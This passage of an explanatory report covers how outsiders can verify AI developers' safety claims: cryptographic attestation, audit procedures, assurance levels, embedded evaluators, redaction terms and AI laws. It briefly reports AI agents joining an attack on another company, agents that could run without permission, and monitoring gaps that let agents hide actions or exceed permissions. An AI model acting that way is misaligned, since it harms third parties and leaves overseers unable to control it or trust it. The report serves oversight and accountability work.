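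Tarnwick would first convert the model into a circuit, a fixed list of the arithmetic steps it performs. From this, the software generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. Tarnwick then runs the model on each test question as usual, and makes a proof that a model with a particular weights hash gives that output for that input. It publishes the proofs together. A reader checks them, confirms that they all have the same weights hash, and works out the score from the outputs. If Tarnwick wants to keep the outputs private, a further proof can show that it added up the score correctly.

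South and colleagues designed this method for cases where only the model is secret. Tarnwick makes the proofs itself, so it has to see the questions, and the method doesn't help the auditor keep its 500 requests private. The proofs also reveal the general type of model, though not its weights.

The other difficulty is that making a proof takes far more computation than running the model. South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models, such as a classifier for handwritten digits, and on limited output from nanoGPT, a small language model based on GPT-2. A language model needs a separate proof for every token. At 500 tokens per answer, Desk's 1,200 answers would need 600,000 proofs. If each took a minute, one machine would need more than a year, although many machines could share the work. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues described the approach as orders of magnitude slower than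 theirs, and neither paper demonstrates it on anything close to a current frontier model.

| | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A genuine chip ran the agreed software on this model and this test, and got this result | A model with these weights gives these outputs |
| What stays secret | The weights and the test | The weights, but not the test |
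| Whom readers must trust | The chip maker, whoever verifies the report, and the authors of any code nobody inspected | The mathematics, and the software that builds the circuit |
| Cost | Under 5% extra on a GPU, by NVIDIA's figures; about 48 times the GPU price in the 2025 prototype | A separate proof for every token, each far more work than the token itself |
| Maturity | A 2026 pilot on one small commercial model | Demonstrations on small models in 2024 |

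An auditor who wants to test a commercial language model privately in 2026 will therefore need an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs may suit a bank's small credit-scoring model better, especially if the bank's customers have no reason to trust the chip maker.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Neither method shows that the test was good, and outsiders can't judge that for themselves when the requests are secret. The signature may not cover the grading either. AVERI's staff graded Gemini's answers after decrypting them, so the attestation could at most show which answers came out of the enclave.

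The signature also doesn't show that customers get the model that passed. Tarnwick could load a more cautious version of Desk into the enclave than the one it sells. The third stage of *Attestable Audits* prevents this, but Tarnwick would have to run Desk in enclaves for every customer and measure the filter and standing instructions along with the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes something similar for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. An outside verifier could check which model, scoring rubric and prompt template the agency used, but applicants couldn't see the rubric and tailor their applications to it.

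South and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation, in which customers occasionally challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the certified model. If Tarnwick used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, and customers challenged 300 answers at random, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one answer from the cheaper model. Tarnwick has to answer before it knows which answers customers will challenge, because otherwise it could use the certified model only for those.

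Finally, a genuine signature doesn't show that Tarnwick reported every run of a public benchmark. Tarnwick can't secretly omit a run of the auditor's private requests, because she has to approve each one, but they could agree to hide a bad result. In the Cambridge design, the enclave publishes an attestation of its software before anyone loads a model. If those attestations went into a public log, anyone could see which tests had started.

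## Auditing the evidence inside the company

An enclave can show that Desk refused 471 of an auditor's 500 requests, but not whether Tarnwick abandoned four earlier tests before the one in its certificate, or whether its staff use a version of Desk without a filter. To find out, the auditor has to work inside the company, where she can read records that Tarnwick will never publish and question the people who wrote them.

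### Agreeing on the claims

Before she opens any records, she and Tarnwick sign a list of claims with a decision rule for each. The refusal claim from the certificate can go on the list unchanged. "Tarnwick logs every action that Desk takes" is too broad, so they narrow it to "In September 2026, Desk's log had an entry for every email that Desk sent through customer 118's mail gateway." One such email missing from the log would contradict the claim.

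They also write down what the audit leaves out. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company. Tarnwick might sell a well-behaved version of Desk while its engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. Or it might protect customers' logins carefully but keep Desk's weights on a poorly secured server. The 99% figure would be true in both cases, but a reader who took "audited" to cover all of Tarnwick would be misled.

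Tarnwick shouldn't decide the scope alone. METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether a malicious user could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), OpenAI supplied guidelines on what would count as in scope for recommendations, and METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI also set the dates for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions. An auditor can accept a narrow scope, but she has to publish it with her findings.

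### Getting in without causing a leak

The contract should list the records the auditor will need. For the refusal claim, these are the requests, answers, grades, register of planned runs and usage records of the servers that ran the tests. After an incident, the auditor will need more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

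Tarnwick can reasonably ask how she will protect all this. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR keeps from most of its own staff. Attackers also target evaluators, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

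Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in an isolated room or computer system and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Tarnwick could also give the auditor a company laptop that stays in the building. The laptop would protect Tarnwick's secrets but not the auditor's, since Tarnwick may be able to see which files she opens and which requests she tests. So the contract should forbid Tarnwick from watching her tests, and she should run the secret ones on a machine that Tarnwick doesn't administer.

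### Tracing records in both directions

Suppose customer 118's gateway recorded 12,000 emails from Desk in September, and Desk's log also has 12,000 email entries. The matching totals are weak evidence that the log is accurate, because they would also match if three emails had gone out without an entry and three entries described emails that never reached the gateway.

The auditor therefore matches individual records in both directions, from the gateway's deliveries to the log and from the log to the gateway. Software can match all 12,000 emails if both records carry correlation identifiers. If she has to match them by hand, she might check a random 300 and find a match for each. By the formula for clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 120 missing emails, so this sample doesn't justify a claim about every email.

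Some mismatches are harmless. For example, Desk may log an email two seconds before midnight on 30 September, and the gateway may record it on 1 October. She and Tarnwick should agree on how to treat such mismatches before the comparison, because afterwards Tarnwick will be tempted to explain every mismatch as harmless.

She needs to check the test records the same way. She starts from the certificate and recounts the 396 from the grades, checks the grades against the answers, and confirms that the files match the published hashes. This finds mistakes in the result Tarnwick published, but not results it didn't publish. To find those, she starts from the register of planned runs and asks for the log of every run that started.

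### Regrading and rerunning a sample

Desk needed to pass on 392 requests and passed on 396, so the claim fails if five of those passes are wrong. The auditor can best use her time on the requests where a single grading error would change the result. If Desk refused a request all three times, Tarnwick's graders would have to be wrong about two of the answers to change the result. But Desk refused 24 requests only twice, and for each of those one wrong grade is enough. She should read all 48 of those refusals before seeing Tarnwick's grades. If, for five of the 24 requests, she finds a half-written malicious program in an answer graded as a refusal, the score falls to 391.

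Before rerunning part of the test, she checks that the hashes of the model, instructions and filter match those in the certificate. She then draws 100 of the 400 requests at random and sends each three times, as the protocol requires. Based on Tarnwick's result, she expects about one failure, though not necessarily on a request that failed before.

If six of her hundred results are failures, she has to explain the difference between the two tests. Together they have ten failures in 500 results, and if chance alone decided where those fell, six or more would land in her hundred less than 1% of the time. Tarnwick may have published the best of several runs. Her server may also have been slower, causing more answers to time out, so she should look for an ordinary explanation before she accuses anybody.

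### Talking to staff

Interviews help the auditor learn how Tarnwick's staff actually work, which may differ from what they wrote down in the records. For example, the policy may require the head of safety to approve each change to the filter, but an engineer may mention that he usually changes it on a Friday and she signs on Monday.

The auditor should also ask the person who ran the harness how often it ran in September, preferably without his manager in the room. Suppose he remembers two earlier runs. She then needs a record to confirm them. Each run produces 1,200 answers, so if the servers' usage records show 3,600 answers for the test account that month, there were three runs, and she can ask for the other two logs by date.

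### Reporting, publishing and checking again

She gives each claim one of Zhao's three verdicts, including "undecidable" where the records can't settle it. It also helps readers to know what she didn't examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a good example. METR says that Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. It says it had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

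The auditor sends Tarnwick a draft before she publishes anything, so that the company can correct factual errors and point out confidential material. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this chance without gaining undue influence over the conclusions.

Finally, each finding needs a list of the conditions under which it stays valid and a plan for checking them. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. At Tarnwick, software could compare the filter's hash with the one on the certificate every hour. A new filter would trigger a rerun of the test, while the auditor might do only a yearly review of how staff approve changes.

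### Four levels of assurance

An audit like this could take three weeks or three years, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because the auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What could still deceive her | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
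|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safeguards on and off; written statements from the company; a few interviews | Any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Hidden systems, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
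| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion among several parties, tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs everywhere, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

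Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

If Tarnwick ran its test five times and published only the best result, the auditor's chance of finding out would depend on the level of the audit. At AAL-1 she asks how many runs there were and largely has to believe the answer. At AAL-2 she reproduces some results and reads samples of the test logs, so she will probably catch Tarnwick if it was careless. She may still miss the other four runs if they took place on servers she doesn't know about. At AAL-3 she has records of how Tarnwick used all its computing power, and unexplained use would lead her to the missing runs. At AAL-4 she also checks the hardware in case Tarnwick falsified those records.

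Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible, apparently because of what each level requires. An AAL-3 auditor needs research that explains what goes on inside the models, and an account of computing use reliable enough to rule out a large secret training run, which they describe as technically challenging. AAL-4 also requires cryptographic record-keeping tools with mathematical proofs of correctness, and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. They have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

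Some obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. The dates in the table also assume that significant investment begins soon. Early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3, since even METR's new arrangement with Anthropic doesn't give METR access to the models' architecture.

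### Evaluators with a desk in the building

METR's arrangement makes it an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside a developer with access to non-public systems, documents and staff. In one earlier trial, which METR reported in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making embedded evaluators a regular practice, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

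In mid-October, Anthropic announced the terms of the outside evaluator METR's access to the company. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that six METR employees get Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

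METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Because some embedded evaluators need approval to publish and others don't, readers need to know which tier produced a report.

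Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. His point about numbers seems right, and is a good reason for METR to list what it didn't have time to read.

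OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

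The AI newsletter thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The engagements are brief, assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four assessors has been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. The newsletter also quotes three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face report and had recently been dismissed by OpenAI. They see the agreements as a retreat from the promise, and one remembers outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

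### Who decides what the public reads

The terms of publication vary even more than the terms of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside four developers could start running without permission or human knowledge. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a test in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The table compares the terms of these two engagements with those of four others.

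| Engagement | Access | Who controlled publication | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information about their use | Companies approved the release of their own private information but not the report, and could leave silently before giving that approval | A general statement that no unmarked redaction was important to the conclusions |
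| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model and a version without safeguards, with raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | METR states that the review changed no conclusions |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact any private information except the broad scope and terms | A general statement, plus notes in the text where both sides agreed on the wording |
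| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July–11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact | The evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people with access like that of internal risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what is missing |
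| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The right to leave silently, listed in the first row, matters more than it may seem. If a fifth developer had joined, read a damning private draft and withdrawn, the public report would have looked the same. The participants also received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But none of them had the right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considers a real improvement on its earlier agreements.

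The general statements about redactions are less informative than they sound, because the evaluator decides what counts as important. METR admits that companies removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, without any note in the text. In the Hugging Face case, the private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, which lets readers see the changes and decide how much they matter.

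The public learned least from the test of OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers found weaknesses that could have let agents hide actions or exceed their permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. A customer reading the results in October therefore couldn't tell how good the current system was. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that the evaluators never meant the pilot to provide full public transparency and that they expect more transparency in future.

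Under its terms for staff interviews, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from errors caused by an engineer's bad memory or a misunderstanding. But auditors interview people largely to learn what isn't in the records, and they will struggle to establish that information another way.

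The rule is still useful because Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If Tarnwick's tester remembered two earlier runs, but the usage records were gone and Tarnwick wouldn't confirm his account, the auditor could at least write that she couldn't establish how many runs there were.

Under OpenAI's other agreements, Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, according to the newsletter thezvi, while Goodfire will publish what it learns. But Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the newsletter describes it as looking a lot like contract work.

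### Are these reports independent?

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argues that the investigators aren't independent, because OpenAI could redact the report, end the arrangement, withdraw their free use of its models, or invite nobody after the next incident. The commenter thinks the investigators did a great job and blames OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on these terms.

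In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In its defence, METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. That understanding was informal, so OpenAI could have abandoned it at any time. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators did edit the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, though they stand by their substantive claims.

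They also have a practical argument for being accommodating. No law required OpenAI to give them access. If an outside report makes a company regret its openness, the next company with an incident may withhold the evidence, and the public will then learn less than it would have from an imperfect report.

Evaluators have published bad news as well as good. They told the public that some 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company, that the monitoring had gaps, and that agents at four developers could plausibly run without permission. OpenAI also invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data and reported that some of it was missing, so evaluators can sometimes get more access by being open about what they lack.

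But evaluators can behave well and still leave things out. METR writes that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim from the Frontier Risk Report when the claim was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. One reason it gives for such choices is its need for good working relationships. Readers can therefore put a fair amount of trust in what METR asserts, but they can't assume that it had nothing else to report.

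Control over scope may matter more than redaction, because excluding a question leaves no visible gap in the report. Other commenters on the same page complain that the investigation was too narrow. The causes of the agents' behaviour were out of scope, and the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The commenters could object to these limits because the investigators disclosed them.

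### Money, conflicts and accreditation

Under its standard policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR gets no funding from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could have managed without the $400,000. Donations can make an evaluator financially independent of a developer, but it still depends on the developer for access to evidence such as the transcripts, which METR couldn't have bought elsewhere.

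Other assessors do take money. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing and never ties payment to a favourable result. That rules out the most direct kind of influence, but an assessor who hopes for another contract next year may still hesitate to criticise the company harshly.

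Anthropic's partnership with Accenture may create a conflict of interest. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and would presumably lose some of that business if it found that the models weren't safe to use. Anthropic regards Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may well be, but readers of an Accenture report should know that the company does both kinds of work.

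The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor should disclose an offer like that in its report, even though the offer doesn't necessarily bias it towards the developer.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, wait before working on the other side. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for the most lenient auditor. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also want research into how someone other than the audited company could pay auditors. A common fund could do this, financed by a levy on all large developers, though somebody would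 still have to decide which auditor gets which job.

Choosing well also requires a way to judge auditors' competence. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for each speciality, because an expert in biological weapons may know little about server security. They would place an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. This body could withdraw accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.

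METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions an existing standard for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, AEF-1, to which METR's staff contributed. The need for such standards will grow in 2028, when, according to MINT Research, Illinois will start requiring the largest developers to commission independent audits. If demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, some developers will hire whoever is available.

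### Terms worth copying

A small company like Tarnwick can't set up an accreditation system, but it can sign a better contract than most of those in the table. Parts of such a contract already have precedents. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato answered a question about redactions by listing them: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. This short answer is more useful than a general assurance because readers learn what kind of material is missing.

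Tarnwick and its auditor could agree on these terms:

> 1. Tarnwick may require the auditor to remove customer data, legally privileged material, working attacks and the text of Desk's instructions. It may not require her to remove anything else, or to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
> 2. The auditor marks each redaction where it occurs and names the kind of material removed.
> 3. She states whether her conclusion depends on that material, and whether a reader who saw it might reasonably reach a different conclusion.
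> 4. If she considers a redaction unjustified, she may publish that opinion without revealing the material.
> 5. Tarnwick has ten working days to point out factual errors. The auditor decides what to correct.
> 6. If either side ends the audit early, the auditor may publish its dates, the agreed claims and the claims she had not settled.

Tarnwick will probably find the sixth term the hardest to accept. METR offered its four participants a silent exit partly to keep good relationships with them, and some developers might not join an audit without one. An auditor who has to give up this term should say so publicly, so that readers know some audits may have gone unreported.

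The published report could then contain notices like these:

> The first redaction covers the wording of 28 requests and Desk's answers, because they are working attacks. The auditor read all of them. Her finding that 396 of 400 requests passed depends partly on this material, but she does not think a reader who saw it would reach a different count. The second redaction covers part of Desk's instructions, which is a trade secret, and no conclusion depends on it. The auditor cannot say whether the published test was the only one, because Tarnwick declined to confirm a staff member's statement and the server's usage records for early September no longer exist.

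## Using published evidence to hold a developer to account

Tarnwick has now published its certificate, its protocol and the auditor's report. These affect what Tarnwick does only if someone who reads them can cost the company money, take it to court or give it more business, so publishing them does not by itself make Desk safer.

### Who has to act

A developer can't easily take back a published statement. If a customer finds "filter 1.7" in her log in November, she can point to the different version named in the certificate, and Tarnwick can't claim it never promised a particular filter. But she needs both documents to do this. A journalist has only the certificate, and the engineer who installed the old filter has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. Tarnwick could also edit its website before anyone notices, so anyone who plans to rely on a statement should save a dated copy.

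Published statements are especially useful to lawyers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of falsely assuring users that its product was safe. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General makes allegations about the defendants' public statements "upon personal knowledge", and about everything else only "upon information and belief". The state can know exactly what OpenAI published, but it has to infer what happened inside the company until a court makes OpenAI hand over its records.

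Rivals and researchers can compare companies that publish. Suppose a competitor's assistant scored 95% under a protocol that required three refusals out of three. A researcher with Tarnwick's test log can recount Desk's answers under that rule and get 93%. The two figures are comparable only if the requests were equally hard, so somebody would have to run the same test on both products, and the competitor has a good reason to pay for it. Nobody can rank a third company that publishes nothing, and buyers may prefer a product with no score to one with a bad score.

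Regulators and courts need a standard to judge a company against, and the law is often too vague to supply one. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, with no threshold for doing so. A company's own policy can fill the gap. If Tarnwick has published a promise to shut Desk down within an hour of a serious alert, a judge doesn't have to work out how quickly a reasonable company would have acted. This only works if a regulator or plaintiff has the right to sue and can get the records. Holding Tarnwick to its promise also gives its lawyers a reason to replace "within an hour" with a vaguer term such as "promptly".

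Buyers can act without waiting for a regulator. A hospital can copy the certificate's validity conditions into its contract and stop paying if Tarnwick changes the filter without a new test. It has to add the conditions before it signs, and it needs another supplier if Tarnwick refuses them.

Insurers can use the same evidence to set a price, at least for ordinary harm such as a payroll file sent to the wrong person. They may not be able to do so for the worst outcomes, and if they can't cover a disaster, they can't use premiums to discourage it. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, Anthropic warned in papers it filed in November, before selling shares to the public, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm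 than the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and several American states now make part of the decision for developers. In the table, "safety framework" means a document that explains how a developer assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models.

| Rules | Developers must publish | Only an authority receives | Developers must keep | Start | Maximum penalty |
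|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For many systems, an entry in an EU database | Logs and technical documents, on request | Logs for at least six months; technical documents for ten years | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to manage the risks | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents | Safety documents for ten years | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
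| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of the risks from internal use | Unredacted originals for five years | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety framework | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Unredacted originals for at least five years | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

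None of these laws requires anyone to publish a log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. This duty starts in December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An office assistant like Desk is probably not high-risk, but a customer who used it to rank job applicants could bring it under these rules.

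Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs. An applicant who learns in the eighth month that a system rejected her may find that the company has already deleted the log without breaking any rule.

Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice and use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the Act. Those that don't sign have to show it some other way. Under the code, the European Commission's AI Office gets the full model report, while the public may get a summary or nothing. This keeps dangerous details from the public, but it leaves researchers and buyers dependent on the AI Office to read the reports carefully and act on what it finds.

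California relies more on the public to hold developers to account. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer writes its own framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking promises that, in 2024, it might have made only in a blog post. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much to promise on each.

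Seth and Sankarapu complain that SB 53 kept the safety claims of an earlier bill, SB 1047, but "dropped the teeth". SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside safety assessments and the ability to shut a model down. Seth and Sankarapu are right that SB 53 dropped both requirements, but they overstate the losses by including civil penalties, since SB 53 has a penalty of its own.

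They argue more broadly that a company can comply with a law without giving anyone the means to check its claims. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and examined seven closely. For each of the seven, they estimated how much access to a model an evaluator would need to verify the required claims, and how much outside evaluators routinely got in 2024 and 2025. Evaluators did not have enough access to verify all the claims in any of the seven. SB 53 received the worst rating, because verifying that a model lacks some catastrophic ability may require evidence from inside the model. Singapore's AI Verify received the best, because many of its claims are narrow enough to test from outside. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and predate METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

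In California and New York, the state may discover a false report only after an incident or a tip from an employee. Illinois's SB 315 partly addresses this problem by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, so someone other than the developer will have to look at the evidence even when nothing has gone wrong.

Two further California bills, described here in their 2025 versions, concern the people who check AI developers. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, who would in return get some protection from claims over injury or property damage. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and to seek it from the most lenient body. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. It would be a sensible precaution if SB 813 became law.

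### A promise without a penalty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no penalty for companies that break it. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As NDTV Profit reported at the time, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

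The accord may still have had some effect. Seven weeks later OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro quotes the company as saying that these "support our commitments" under the accord. But Altman had already promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed, and OpenAI was under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and from several state governments, so nobody can tell how much the accord contributed.

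A company can also face legal consequences over an unenforceable promise if it falsely claims to have kept it. No court could make Tarnwick hire an auditor just because it had joined the accord, but if it did nothing and then advertised that it complied, a state could sue it for deceiving customers. Companies can avoid such suits by not saying whether they comply, so they take on little legal risk by signing an accord that doesn't require them to report.

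### Have companies kept their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what each company had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that measure.

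A zero means that a company published nothing that earned a point. The company may still protect its weights without publishing how, since companies have some reason to be discreet about security. The study therefore measures whether outsiders could confirm that companies kept their promises, and mostly they couldn't. It has no comparison group, so it can't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

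Since October 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured how much AI developers disclose. It scores each developer on the same 100 questions, on subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and use after release, with one point for each satisfactory answer. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition to 58 in the second, in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and developers disclosed information that was not previously public on an average of about 17 questions each.

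This is reasonably good evidence that companies publish more when somebody asks for specific facts and ranks the answers. The improvement didn't last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40 for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline, because the 2025 edition had some new and harder questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A developer could have published as much as before and received a lower score. The gap between 95 and 14 comes from a single edition, so these changes don't affect it. It also shows that a company can work in this industry without being secretive.

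Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American developers ended up in the middle because they avoid the embarrassment of coming last there and would gain little from coming first. If so, comparison gives companies a reason to move away from the bottom but little reason to improve further, unless buyers begin to reward the top scorers. The index counts disclosures, so a company whose score rises from 40 to 80 has not necessarily made its models safer.

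### California's suit against OpenAI

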